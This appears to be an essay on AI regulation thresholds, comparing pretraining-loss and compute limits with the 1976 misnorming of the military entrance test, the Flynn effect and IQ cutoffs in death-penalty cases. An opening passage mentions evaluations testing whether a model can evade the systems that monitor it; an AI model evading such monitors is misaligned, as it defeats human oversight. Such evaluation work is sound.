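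Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measurements: a capability score taken after all training, such as the ECI; direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it; and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. This would cover much more of the problem than loss does, but it would require a rule for when the measurements disagree.

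The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, took a position between those of the two companies. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They conclude that it would help, but less than other ways of slowing down.

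Larsen and colleagues share Kaplan's concern about later training. They think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter successors without anyone breaking the limit. They also raise a problem that no measurement can fix, which is that companies would keep inventing better training methods while the limit was in force and could use them all at once when it ended or somebody broke it. To reduce this "overhang", they would also limit work on new pretraining methods.

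Pachocki had listed four difficulties himself. Larsen and colleagues agree with him about advances outside pretraining but are less troubled by the others. They think a competent third party could build a shared set of text for comparing companies, whose loss figures currently use different data and units. They are not very concerned that loss is only distantly related to practical tests of danger, or that nobody knows how low it can go, because they want a slowdown now. Someone who wanted a limit only when models became dangerous would need to take both problems more seriously. For example, reducing loss on OpenAI's code from 0.70 to 0.65 removes half of the remaining error if the lowest achievable loss is 0.60, but only an eighth if it is 0.30.

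### Where one number is good enough

Kaplan's description of loss as a floor suggests how a law could use it. A model with a very low loss is almost certainly capable of a great deal, so a loss below a set threshold would be a good reason to examine the model closely. But a loss above the threshold should not exempt a model from anything, because it might be just as capable after further training. The army used Beta in roughly this way, to choose which men a psychologist should see. It could at least expect, though, that most of the men who passed did not need to see one.

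As a trigger for closer examination, loss has two advantages over the compute thresholds now in law. First, it reflects improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations does not capture. This already matters because, as Faisal reports, Anthropic disclosed that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California and New York. Second, a developer can measure loss during pretraining, months before there is a finished product to test. The disadvantage is that a regulator would need access to the model and to suitable unseen text, whereas a compute threshold requires only an honest count.

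A capability index is suited to a different purpose, measuring how large a step each new model is. Amodei's proposed speed limit depends on this measurement, which raw benchmark scores cannot provide and an index can at least provide consistently. Anthropic has used its own index this way, reporting that Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points, or about five months, ahead of its earlier trend. The result still depends on which benchmarks go into the index. Epoch has also revised the statistical method for its index, and Barry explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new version gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. A law that used the index would have to specify the version.

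Neither measure can rule out a specific danger. The correlations behind a general score come from general-purpose models and may not hold for a small model trained mainly to attack computer networks. Such a model might have a poor score on the ECI and an unremarkable loss on ordinary text. A legislature that adopted a general threshold would need a separate way to cover that model, like the European Commission's power to designate a model that falls below the EU's compute threshold.

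## What happens when the scale behind a fixed number is wrong or out of date?

Even if a legislature's cutoff never changes, the scores it applies to can be wrong. Sometimes the scale's developers make a mistake, and scores are wrong from the start. This happened with the US military's entrance test in 1976, and the services admitted about 360,000 recruits who should have been ineligible. In other cases, a scale is accurate when new but becomes outdated because the test-takers change while the norm group stays the same, a problem called norm drift. IQ scales have drifted by about 3 points a decade, enough to decide some death-penalty cases. AI thresholds can fail in both ways, and they become outdated much faster.

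### A faulty conversion table

The percentiles on the military's entrance score, the AFQT, originally compared each applicant with the people serving in the American forces at the end of 1944. Whenever the services introduced a new version of the test, they needed a table to convert right answers into percentiles on that 1944 scale. A careful way to make the table is to give both versions to the same group and match scores that have the same share of the group below them. If 30% of the group get fewer than 45 answers right on the old version and 30% get fewer than 39 right on the new one, 39 on the new version should count the same as 45 on the old.

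In January 1976, after a few years of each service using its own tests, the Defense Department introduced new common versions. *The "Misnorming" of the U.S. Military's Entrance Examination* (Angrist, 1993) describes how officials skipped the careful matching and relied on "a variety of ad hoc procedures". They compared the new versions with one older test for Navy and Air Force recruits and with a different one for low-scoring applicants. The resulting table was far too generous.

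Boyer (1981), in *Performance of Navy Service Members Erroneously Enlisted*, a thesis by a Navy officer, prints the faulty percentiles next to the corrected ones. These are some of the rows:

| Raw score (out of 70) | Percentile on the faulty table | Corrected percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 17 | 12 |
| 31 | 30 | 17 |
| 32 | 33 | 18 |
| 39 | 49 | 31 |
| 41 | 58 | 35 |
| 50 | 75 | 60 |
| 60 | 92 | 84 |

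The error was small for high scores and large in the range where the services decided whom to accept. By the standards Boyer uses, the Navy required men without a high school diploma to score at or above the 31st percentile, and men with one to score at or above the 17th. A man without a diploma should have needed a raw score of 39, but 32 was enough. A score of 41 made a recruit look better than average when he was really at the 35th percentile.

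### How the error came to light

Signs of trouble appeared by April 1976. That September the Defense Department made a first correction. Its revised table lowered scores in the upper and middle categories but left them much too high at the lower end, which mattered most for enlistment.

CNA's *Solving a Marine Corps Recruiting Mystery* reports that the Marine Corps' new recruits were, according to their test scores, the brightest it had ever had. Drill instructors disagreed. General Robert Barrow, who was in charge of recruit training, told the CNA analyst Bill Sims that the new men were "not bad people, they're just slow, really slow". Sims found that scores at the low end were 15 to 17 percentile points too high. He also found that some recruiters were coaching applicants, which was a second cause of the high scores.

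The Office of the Secretary of Defense doubted that the test could be so badly wrong. It had an obvious reason to hope Sims was mistaken, because his result embarrassed the all-volunteer force, which had replaced the draft only in 1973. But it also had a good reason for doubt, since CNA had studied only Marine recruits. The office ordered a study of applicants to all the services, and the Army Research Institute confirmed the error in October 1979. Three more studies confirmed it the following spring. The services adopted a corrected table in October 1980, almost five years after the faulty one came into use.

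Nobody could have found this error by studying the scores alone. A bad conversion table doesn't make a test less consistent, so retesting the same recruits would have shown nothing wrong. The evidence came first from instructors who worked with the recruits every day and then from older tests with sound norms.

### What the cutoff was worth

The mistake created an experiment that no military would have run on purpose, because the services admitted a great many people the test was meant to keep out. An entrance test normally gives no information about how rejected applicants would have performed, because they never do the job.

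Boyer followed 12,781 men who joined the Navy between July and September 1977. About 3% of them were in the two lowest categories, IV and V, on the faulty table, compared with about 25% on the corrected one. Boyer found that 1,581 of the men should have been ineligible, and compared them with the rest after nearly three years.

The ineligible men did worse overall. Leaving aside a small group with unusual schooling, about 57% of them were still in the Navy, compared with about 71% of the eligible men. But most of that gap came from education. Nearly three quarters of the ineligible men had no high school diploma, compared with a quarter of the eligible ones. Among men with similar schooling, the gap nearly closed:

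| Group | Still serving | Completed a Navy trade school |
|---|---|---|
| High school graduates, eligible | 79% | 57% |
| High school graduates, ineligible | 75% | 19% |
| Non-graduates, eligible | 55% | 29% |
| Non-graduates, ineligible | 51% | 14% |

An ineligible graduate was much more likely to stay than an eligible man who had left school early. If the Navy mainly wanted recruits who would serve out their terms, the diploma was a better guide than the test. The test was more useful for predicting who would complete training. Those figures need care, though, because they count men the Navy never sent to a trade school as well as men who went and failed, and the Navy used the same set of tests to decide who could train for which job.

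Boyer found that 26 of the 87 men in Category V, whom the law barred completely, met all three of his standards for success: promotion, trade school and staying in. That 30% rate is very odd, because only 3% of the ineligible men in the top part of Category IV met all three. Boyer cautions that the group was small, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain a difference this large. Some of these men's scores may have been recorded wrongly.

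Boyer concluded that the Navy should not lower its standards as long as it could find enough recruits. His evidence supports this more strongly for technical jobs than for enlistment in general, which shows that the case for a cutoff depends heavily on its purpose. Without this accident, the Navy would have had little evidence on whether the men it rejected would have stayed.

Angrist used the same error to study who gets in when a standard changes. He cites Mark Eitelberg's estimate that 25.6% of all men who enlisted between 1976 and 1980, and 41% of the Black men, would not have qualified on a correct scale. Correcting the table therefore had a large effect on Black applicants. The share of nonwhite male applicants who met a basic standard of schooling and test scores fell from 61% in 1979 to 48% in 1981, while the share of white male applicants who met it fell from 87% to 76%.

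Those figures understate the difference, because many qualified applicants change their minds and never enlist. Angrist linked applicants' records to recruits' records and estimated how many enlistments the services lost for each applicant they disqualified. They lost 477 enlistments for every 1,000 white applicants they turned away and 575 for every 1,000 nonwhite applicants. A forecast based only on test scores would have missed that qualified nonwhite applicants were more likely to enlist, perhaps because they had fewer good civilian jobs to choose from.

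### Two companies, two scales

AI developers could easily repeat the mistake of 1976 with pretraining loss, which OpenAI has proposed as one basis for common safety limits. Companies usually report loss as an average per token. But each company has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and some tokenizers cut it into longer pieces than others. A longer piece is harder to predict, so the average loss rises even if the model is equally good at predicting the text as a whole:

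loss per token = −ln(probability of the whole text) / number of tokens

Suppose two companies test their models on the same 1,000 characters of code, and both models give the whole text the same probability, e^(−200). The first company's tokenizer cuts the text into 250 tokens, so its loss per token is 200/250, or 0.80. The second company's tokenizer cuts it into 200 tokens, so its loss per token is 1.00. A rule against going below 0.90 would stop only the first company, although the two models predict equally well.

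Dividing by something that does not depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of characters, fixes this. Both models then have a loss of 0.20 per character. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), Ivanov adjusted for tokenizers in this general way when he compared 19 models published for anyone to run.

The companies would also have to use the same text. OpenAI uses its own code, and Toby Ord has objected that recent models train more heavily on code, which could make progress look faster than it is. Ivanov's results are reassuring. He measured loss on nine sets of text, all written after the models' training data ended, and grouped them into web pages, code and a miscellaneous mix. The models ranked similarly in all three groups, though the rankings agreed less well between single sets.

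Fixing a scale is easier for AI than it was for the military, which had to persuade thousands of people to take two tests. An evaluator with access to two models can run both on the same text at any time. But it should check the scale near the limit, because the military's repair of September 1976 improved its table at the top and left it wrong near the cutoff. A loss limit would apply to models at least as strong as the best unreleased ones, which are stronger than Ivanov's, and nobody outside the companies has checked the comparison at that level.

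### How IQ norms age

IQ scores can become misleading even when the test's publisher made no mistakes. For most of the twentieth century, each generation of Americans did better on intelligence tests than the one before. A person who takes an old test is therefore compared with a lower-scoring norm group, and gets a higher score than on a new test. This is called the Flynn effect, after the researcher James Flynn.

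Psychologists measure it by giving the same people an old test and a new one. In one such comparison, 240 people took the third and fourth editions of the Wechsler adult test, whose norms were 11 years apart. They averaged 102.9 on the older edition and about 99.5 on the newer, which is a gain of 0.31 points a year. Flynn (2009), in *The WAIS-III and WAIS-IV*, collected 14 comparisons of this kind and found an average of 0.311 points a year. He proposed a simple correction:

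corrected score = score − 0.3 × (year of the test − year of the norms)

For example, a prisoner who scored 74 on a test with 20-year-old norms would lose 0.3 × 20, or 6 points. The corrected score would be 68, which is below a cutoff of 70.

A 6-point error in an IQ scale matters more at the edge of the bell curve than in the middle. If the whole population has gained 6 points since the publisher set the norms, a score of 70 on the old scale is equivalent to 64 on a current one. Only about 0.8% of people score 64 or below on current norms, compared with 2.3% who score 70 or below. The old test would therefore miss nearly two thirds of the people the cutoff was meant to cover.

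Tomoe Kanaya, Matthew Scullin and Stephen Ceci (2003) found the effect in real diagnoses. They examined nearly 9,000 special-education assessments from nine American school districts, covering the period when schools moved to a new edition of the Wechsler test for children. Children near the cutoff lost an average of 5.6 points when they moved from the old edition to the new one, and schools were more likely to diagnose them with intellectual disability than similar children who took the same edition twice. The drop is close to the 5.1 points that Flynn's formula predicts for norms 17 years apart. Retesting is unlikely to explain it, because unusually low scorers tend to do slightly better the second time.

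### Whether courts should correct for it

Flynn's main argument for correcting scores is that without correction, whether a prisoner is executed could depend on his school's budget. He imagines identical twins at different schools in 1975. One takes a new test with norms from 1972 and scores 67. The other takes an old test with norms from 1947–48 and scores 74.35. Both later commit a capital crime, and on these scores only the first is exempt from execution. The correction subtracts 0.9 points from the first score and 8.25 from the second, making both 66.1.

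Prosecutors have replied that the rate is too uncertain to use in court. Flynn's 14 estimates range from a loss of about 0.1 points a year to a gain of 0.9. But most of the extreme values come from tests whose norms are seven years apart or less, where an error of a point or two greatly changes the yearly rate. When he compared successive editions of the same Wechsler tests, the four estimates averaged 0.299 and were close together. Flynn compares refusing to correct scores to trusting a town clock that everyone knows is an hour slow, because the witnesses' watches differ by a few minutes. Refusing to correct amounts to using a rate of zero, which fits the evidence much worse than 0.3 does.

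A second objection is that an average gain need not apply to a particular prisoner. That is true, but an IQ score always compares one person with a group. The correction replaces an old comparison group with an estimate of the current one, and does not assume that the prisoner has become more intelligent.

The rate could still be wrong for a given test or period. When the military compared its corrected 1944 scale with one based on young Americans in 1980, the two were similar, although Flynn's rate would suggest a gap of about 10 IQ points. The comparison is imperfect because the 1944 group consisted of people the services had already selected. In Norway, which has given conscripts the same test since 1954, scores rose until 1993 and later fell. Flynn noted that gains had stopped in Scandinavia, and he treated the American rate as a rough prediction for tests given after 2006. If a court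 wrote 0.3 into law permanently, that number could also go out of date.

Some courts subtract points from IQ scores for the Flynn effect while others ignore it, according to *Scientific Evidence* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard. In *A More Intelligent and Just "Atkins"*, Young found similar inconsistency and argued for correction. Tennessee's highest court ruled in *Coleman v. State* (2011) that an expert may take old norms into account. According to *Review of IQ Scores Remains Part of Alabama's Standard*, a federal appeals court considered the Flynn effect in an Alabama case but rejected the prisoner's claim because he had no history of low intellectual functioning before age 18. Another federal appeals court, in *Smith v. Duckworth* (2016), let Oklahoma apply a strict cutoff and refuse to consider old norms.

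The fullest argument against correction is in the Sixth Circuit's *Black v. Carpenter* (2017). Byron Black had murdered his girlfriend and her two young daughters in Tennessee in 1988. As an adult he scored 76 in 1989, 73 in 1993, 76 in 1997, and 69 and 57 in 2001. His experts said that the 73 should be 69 and that the 1997 score should be 70 or 71. A psychologist for the state testified that correcting old scores was not standard practice. This objection is weaker than it sounds because a psychologist can usually give a patient the newest test, while a court often has to rely on whatever test a school or prison used decades earlier.

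Black lost mainly because of his childhood scores, which ranged from 83 to 97. The judges noted that subtracting 8 points from the lowest score for measurement error and 4 for old norms would still leave 71. They didn't need to decide whether to correct for the Flynn effect, so Chief Judge Guy Cole declined to join that part of the opinion. Tennessee executed Black in August 2025.

The other two judges rejected correction anyway. They imagined that the Supreme Court had decided *Atkins* in 1917, and concluded that by now a 30-point correction would exempt most living Americans from execution. Their example takes 30 points off a score that needs no correction. An average person who takes a test in 2017 with 2017 norms scores 100, and the formula deducts nothing because the norms are new. On 1917 norms the same person would score about 130, and the formula would deduct 30 points to give 100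 again.

They had a better case when they called the Flynn effect itself puzzling. If people really are becoming more intelligent, updating the norms often would hide the change. A state could reasonably ask whether the exemption is for the lowest 2.3% of the population in every generation or for people below a fixed level of ability. For IQ, the legal answer is mostly the first, because the usual definition sets the cutoff at two standard deviations below the average, and the average moves.

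Higher scores also do not seem to have made everyday life easier for people near the cutoff. American schoolchildren gained more than 4 points on the Wechsler test between 1989 and 2002, but Flynn found no gain on the Vineland scales, which measure how well people cope with daily tasks. People at the bottom of the range still need about as much help as they did before. This is a strong reason to compare prisoners with people of their own time.

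The U.S. Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement. In May 2026 it dismissed *Hamm v. Smith*, a case about how to weigh several IQ scores, without setting a rule. For now, a score of 74 on the same outdated test can lead to different results in different courts.

### How the Army prepared for new norms

The military handled its ageing norms much better than it had handled the new test of 1976. In 2004 it was still comparing applicants with young people from 1980, but it planned to switch that July to a sample from 1997. Young people had improved between the two samples, so the same answers would earn a lower percentile under the new norms. Greenston (2004) worked out the effects on the Army before the switch, in *Examining the Impact of ASVAB Renorming Upon Selection and Classification*.

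One analysis covered 253,561 applicants to the Regular Army from 2002 and 2003 who had scored at least 31, the usual minimum, on their first attempt. On the 1997 norms, the same answers would put 6.9% of them, about 17,500 people, below that minimum. The share at or above the 50th percentile, which the Army uses as a mark of quality, would fall from 68% to 64%.

As in 1980, the change would affect some groups more than others. Among applicants in the 2002 data who had qualified, about 13.5% of Black applicants and 5.1% of white applicants would drop below the minimum. The figures for both years were 8.9% for women and 6.4% for men.

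The Army then had to choose between keeping the same minimum rank and keeping the test equally hard to pass. For enlistment, it kept the minimum at the 31st percentile, so recruits needed the same rank among young people of their time but had to answer more questions correctly. Lowering the percentile would have kept the test as hard as before but accepted recruits with a lower rank. For the separate scores that decide who can train for which job, the Army adjusted the cutoffs slightly so that roughly the same share of recruits would still qualify.

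Both choices are sensible. The Army reports recruit quality by comparing recruits with the nation's youth, so the comparison should be current. But a mechanic's job does not get harder when teenagers get better at tests. A court that leaves an old IQ score uncorrected also chooses between these two kinds of standard, usually without saying so.

### How a compute threshold ages

A compute threshold ages because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same computing power. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and elsewhere (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated from models of 2012 to 2023 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a gain of nearly three times a year. If the gain stays the same, the compute needed to match today's model falls like this:

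compute needed after t years = compute needed today / (yearly gain)^t

If the number of operations needed for an ability falls threefold each year, one that takes 10^25 today will take 10^25 / 27, or about 4 × 10^23, in three years. The estimated halving time has a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The table shows how that range affects the EU's threshold.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
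|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.6 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 5.3 × 10^23 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^22 |
| 5.3 times | 1.9 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^22 | 2.4 × 10^21 |

Even on the lowest estimate, a developer could match the ability after three years with about a sixth of the compute. The current rate may be higher than three, because OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, though larger training runs may explain some of that. The thresholds in California and New York are already becoming outdated, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below them.

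*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that AI laws around the world assume that developers improve models mainly through larger pretraining runs. A count of training operations misses gains from other sources, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. The EU's AI Act counts the cumulative compute used for training, and Caputo doubts that this wording could stretch to cover reasoning at the time of use.

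Caputo wrote when many researchers thought that pretraining was running out of good data, and he took that possibility seriously. Progress in pretraining has since sped up, but his conclusion still holds because the other sources of improvement have kept growing too. He also expected the EU's compute threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, since regulators with few staff need a clear number to decide where to look. If he is right, the threshold's age also matters more.

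It is easier to tell that a compute threshold is out of date than to decide how to update it, because the right direction depends on the threshold's purpose. A legislature worried about a fixed danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, should lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. If it wants to cover only the most advanced models, it should raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. The EU's definition refers to the most advanced models, and by that standard 10^25 is now too low, because the largest runs are well past it. But many of the Act's duties concern dangers that a model still poses after stronger ones appear. The Army could treat enlistment and job training separately because it had a cutoff for each, whereas the EU uses one threshold both to identify the most advanced models and to guard against fixed dangers.

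### Rising ability at the same loss

A limit on pretraining loss would go out of date more slowly than a compute threshold, but it would still go out of date as developers improved later training. Ivanov estimated how fast, using open models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and pretraining loss. Together, these explained 90% of the variation in scores.

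Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval: 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of their progress would have continued if pretraining had not improved. At 6.9 points a year, models with the same loss would gain about 21 points in three years, roughly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if his result also holds for the leading companies' private models. The result may also not hold under a cap, because his models come from a period when developers could improve pretraining and later training at the same time. If a cap pushed them into more reinforcement learning, as Kaplan expects, ability at a fixed loss might rise faster than 6.9 points a year.

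A regulator could correct for this by adjusting for the date, as Flynn does with old norms. To hold ability constant, it would have to set the limit at a higher loss each year. But Ivanov has data on only 19 models from 18 months, compared with the half-century of test data behind Flynn's rate.

### When a benchmark runs out

Benchmarks age by becoming too easy. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

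A law that took effect at 50% on this test would have seemed far from applying in the summer of 2025 and out of date 14 months later. It would also have become useless for ranking the models above the cutoff. In the formula behind Epoch's index, with slope a = 1, a gain of one unit of capability raises a model's score from 50% to 73%. The same gain raises a score of 97.6% to only 99.1%, a difference of less than one problem on a test of 50.

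IQ tests avoid this for ordinary adults because average scores change slowly. A gain of 3 points a decade is a fifth of a standard deviation, so a publisher can release a new edition every 10 or 15 years and keep most of the test. An AI benchmark may last little more than a year. Its replacement must be linked to the old scale through models tested on both, or a threshold set on the old test will have no clear meaning on the new one. The Defense Department got this kind of link wrong in 1976, despite having far more time to prepare.

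### Drift in the opposite direction

Old IQ norms make people look more able than they are in comparison with their contemporaries, so the correction lowers their scores. An old compute threshold needs the opposite correction, which raises the estimate of what newer models can do, because a model trained with 10^25 operations in 2026 can do much more than one trained with the same number in 2023.

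Compute measures what goes into a model, while an IQ test measures what a person can do. The closest human equivalent to a compute threshold would be a law that used years of schooling instead of a test score. If schools began to teach three times as much each year, people with ten years of schooling would be far more able than before, but their legal classification would stay the same.

The people who know most about a scale's drift don't always have a reason to mention it. Prisoners' lawyers have raised the Flynn effect for two decades, but AI developers have little reason to point out that a capability threshold has become too weak.

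New norms can also cause a problem in AI regulation that they don't cause in IQ testing. The Sixth Circuit worried that frequent new norms would hide a rise in ability. This hardly matters in a prisoner's case, because the legal test is how he compares with other people, but regulators need to detect a rise in a dangerous model's ability.

Suppose a company judges each new model by how much it adds to the help already available, as Reflection did when it compared Beam with a competitor's model. If every model gives a novice 10% more help than the one before, no release will look like a large step, but after ten releases the novice will have about 2.6 times (1.1^10) as much help as at the start. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons avoids this problem because its baseline stays fixed at the tools available in 2021.

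## How should a rule treat measurement error near the line?

Even an up-to-date test gives scores that vary by chance, so some people whose true score is below a cutoff will score just above it. The U.S. Supreme Court has ruled that a state must allow for this before it executes a prisoner, but it never said how large the allowance should be. The right size depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, so it can't be calculated from statistics alone. AI developers have the same problem when tests place a model close to a capability threshold. Since 2025 they have sometimes applied safeguards to a model because they could not rule out that it was over the threshold.

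### A ban without a definition

The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002) that the Constitution bans executing people with intellectual disability. Daryl Atkins had abducted and murdered an airman, Eric Nesbitt, in 1996. He scored 59 on a standard Wechsler intelligence test given by a psychologist for the defence. A psychologist for the state thought Atkins had at least average intelligence but did not give him an intelligence test. The jury sentenced him to death.

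The Court ruled for Atkins by six votes to three. The majority counted 18 death-penalty states that had exempted people with intellectual disability, and gave more weight to the steady movement toward exemption than to the number of states. It also argued that such people are less to blame for their crimes, less likely to be deterred by the death penalty, and more likely to confess to crimes they did not commit.

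The Court left the states to work out who qualified. A footnote gave the usual cutoff as "between 70 and 75 or lower" and estimated that 1 to 3% of the population met it. That estimate fits a cutoff of 70 but not one of 75. On the bell curve, about 2.3% of people score 70 or below and about 4.8% score 75 or below. In a country with some 270 million adults, raising the cutoff from 70 to 75 increases the group from about 6 million people to about 13 million.

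Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, pointed out that 18 states were only 47% of the 38 with a death penalty, and that most of their laws were very new. He objected more deeply to having a category at all. He thought that blame depended on how severe the disability was and how terrible the crime, and that a fixed rule would stop juries from weighing both. This objection applies to any cutoff, since people just above and just below it hardly differ. The majority did not trust juries with the question because they may take a disability as a sign that the defendant will be dangerous in future, so that evidence meant to save him counts against him.

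Measurement error did not matter to the ruling, because Atkins's score of 59 was 11 points below 70, or more than three SEMs on a test with an SEM of 3. But when psychologists tested him again a few years later, he scored 74 and 76. If each score has an SEM of 3, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points, so a rise of 15 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. Practice, effort or years of working with his lawyers may have contributed. In 2005 a Virginia jury found that he was not intellectually disabled. A judge later reduced his sentence to life in prison because of misconduct by the prosecutors.

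### One point in Florida

Freddie Lee Hall and an accomplice murdered Karol Hurst in 1978. Hall's teachers had repeatedly identified him as intellectually disabled, and the judge who sentenced him found substantial evidence that he had had the disability all his life. Over 40 years he took nine IQ tests and scored between 60 and 80. The Florida court excluded the two scores below 70 for evidentiary reasons, which left seven between 71 and 80. Because none was 70 or lower, the court rejected his claim of intellectual disability regardless of the evidence about his daily life.

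In 2014 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Hall by five votes to four. It held that when a score falls within the test's margin of error, a state must let the prisoner present other evidence, including evidence about adaptive functioning. The Court left open whether Hall was intellectually disabled, and Florida's supreme court decided in 2016 that he was. He then left death row.

Justice Alito's dissent disputed the majority's claim that the country had rejected strict cutoffs. The majority had counted 41 states on Hall's side, but 19 of them had abolished or suspended the death penalty. Among the country's other 31 states, Alito counted 12 that allowed for measurement error, 10 that did not require it and nine that had not settled the matter. He was right that a state with no executions has taken no position on how to interpret test scores when deciding who can be executed.

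He also warned against tying the Constitution to the views of professional bodies, because those views change. In 1992 the main American association for intellectual disability widened its cutoff from 70 to "approximately 70 to 75". By 2000 only four states used the new definition, while 44 still used the one from 1983, and in 2002 the association went back to about 70. These changes are a good argument against copying a number from a manual, but a weaker one against allowing for error at all, because psychologists have reported IQ scores as ranges since at least the 1940s.

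### A 74 in Texas

The U.S. Supreme Court used the range to settle the IQ question in *Moore v. Texas* (2017). Bobby James Moore shot and killed a clerk while robbing a supermarket in 1980. At 13 he did not understand the days of the week and could barely tell the time. A Texas judge averaged six of his IQ scores, got 70.66, and concluded that he was intellectually disabled.

The state's highest criminal court disagreed and rejected all the scores except a 78 and a 74. It accepted that the 74 represented a range of 69 to 79 but placed Moore in the upper part of that range, because he had probably been depressed and making little effort when he took the test on death row.

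The Supreme Court reversed this by five votes to three. It held that other sources of error in testing a particular person cannot narrow the range that comes from the test itself. Since the bottom of Moore's range was 69, Texas had to consider his adaptive functioning properly. It had used seven questions of its own invention, such as whether he could lie effectively, which even the dissenters found unacceptable. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026), Texas again found that Moore was not disabled, and the Supreme Court concluded that he was when the case returned two years later, in 2019.

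Chief Justice John Roberts complained in his 2017 dissent that the ruling on IQ depended on the prisoner's score range being 69 to 79 instead of 70 to 80. He was off by one point, because the majority's wording also covers a range that starts at exactly 70, but a single point must still matter somewhere. The majority answered that the point decided only whether a court had to hear more evidence, not whether the prisoner would live. This improves on Florida's rule, under which one point could end the case.

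Roberts had a better argument about the depression. The SEM covers only random error, and a depressed man who isn't trying will probably score below his ability, so it can be reasonable to move the whole range up. But the Texas court had no estimate of how much depression had lowered Moore's score, and a judge who may adjust a score without such an estimate can choose which side of 70 it falls on.

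### How wide is the range?

The Court did not choose a confidence level in either case. In *Hall*, it gave a score of 71 a range of 68.5 to 73.5 at 68% confidence and 66 to 76 at 95%. Both ranges include 70, so Hall would have won at either level. For slightly higher scores, the outcome depends on the confidence level, as this table shows for a test with an SEM of 3. The last column uses the common shortcut of centring the range on the observed score.

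| Score | 68% range | 95% range | Chance that the true score is 70 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 68 to 74 | 65.1 to 76.9 | 37% |
| 72 | 69 to 75 | 66.1 to 77.9 | 25% |
| 73 | 70 to 76 | 67.1 to 78.9 | 16% |
| 74 | 71 to 77 | 68.1 to 79.9 | 9% |
| 75 | 72 to 78 | 69.1 to 80.9 | 5% |
| 76 | 73 to 79 | 70.1 to 81.9 | 2% |

A prisoner who scores 74 or 75 has a range entirely above 70 at 68% confidence, but not at 95%. If the Court had used the 68% range on such a test, Texas could have relied on Moore's IQ score alone, without considering other evidence about his life.

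Alito saw this problem in 2014 and could not tell whether the majority meant a fixed limit of 75 or a range of one or two standard errors of measurement (SEMs). Professional bodies had arrived at 75 by assuming an SEM of three to five points and adding one SEM to the cutoff of 70. But the SEM of Hall's latest test was 2.16, which puts 75 more than two SEMs above the cutoff. A fixed limit of 75 therefore makes the same allowance for an imprecise test as for a precise one, which needs less.

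*Hall* did not specify a confidence level, so its readers have supplied their own. *Intellectual Disability, IQ Measurement Error, and the Death Penalty* (2014), a note in a journal of psychiatry and law, described the question in *Hall* as whether a 95% confidence interval should replace the fixed line. Twelve years after the decision, Alito wrote in his dissent in *Hamm v. Smith* that *Hall* had "left lower courts guessing" about the level.

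### "Could be" and "probably is"

A range that includes 70 shows that a prisoner's true score could be 70 or below, but not that it probably is. States may require a prisoner to prove intellectual disability by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not, and Hall's lawyers accepted this. Alito argued that the majority had quietly replaced that standard. With a range of one SEM, a prisoner could satisfy the IQ requirement with about a 17% chance that the true score is 70 or below. With a range of two SEMs, a 2.5% chance would be enough.

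His arithmetic is right, but he applied it to the wrong stage of the case. The majority used the range to decide when a court must hear more evidence, and the prisoner still has to prove his claim. A court can consistently use a low probability as the threshold for hearing more evidence and 50% as the threshold for accepting the claim, much as a doctor orders a scan for a patient who probably doesn't have cancer.

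Further evidence can also turn "could be" into "probably is". Suppose a prisoner scores 72, with a 25% chance (odds of 1 to 3) that his true score is 70 or below. Suppose also that his school record and his difficulties with money and housework are four times as common among people at or below 70 as among people just above it. This evidence raises the odds to 4 to 3, a probability of 57%. At a score of 75, where the chance starts at about 5%, the same evidence would raise it only to 17%, and he would lose.

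Alito would not allow this step. He regards low intelligence and poor adaptive functioning as separate requirements, so in his view evidence of one cannot prove the other. A person can indeed cope badly for reasons unrelated to intelligence. But if the two tend to go together, evidence of one changes the probability of the other, and a court that ignores it discards relevant information.

The disagreement returned in *Hamm*. Alito objected that lower courts had spared Joseph Smith because his true IQ "could be" 70 or less. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied, in a concurrence in the U.S. Supreme Court's dismissal of the case that only Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined, that the trial judge had gone further, weighing all the evidence and finding that Smith more likely than not had significantly low intellectual functioning.

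### What each mistake costs

Decision theory offers a simple rule for how much doubt should be enough to act on. Let C1 be the cost of a needless restriction and C2 the cost of a missed danger, and let p be the probability that a model is over the line. Restricting the model has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, because the restriction does no good if the model is under the line. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C2. Restricting it is the better choice when:

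p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

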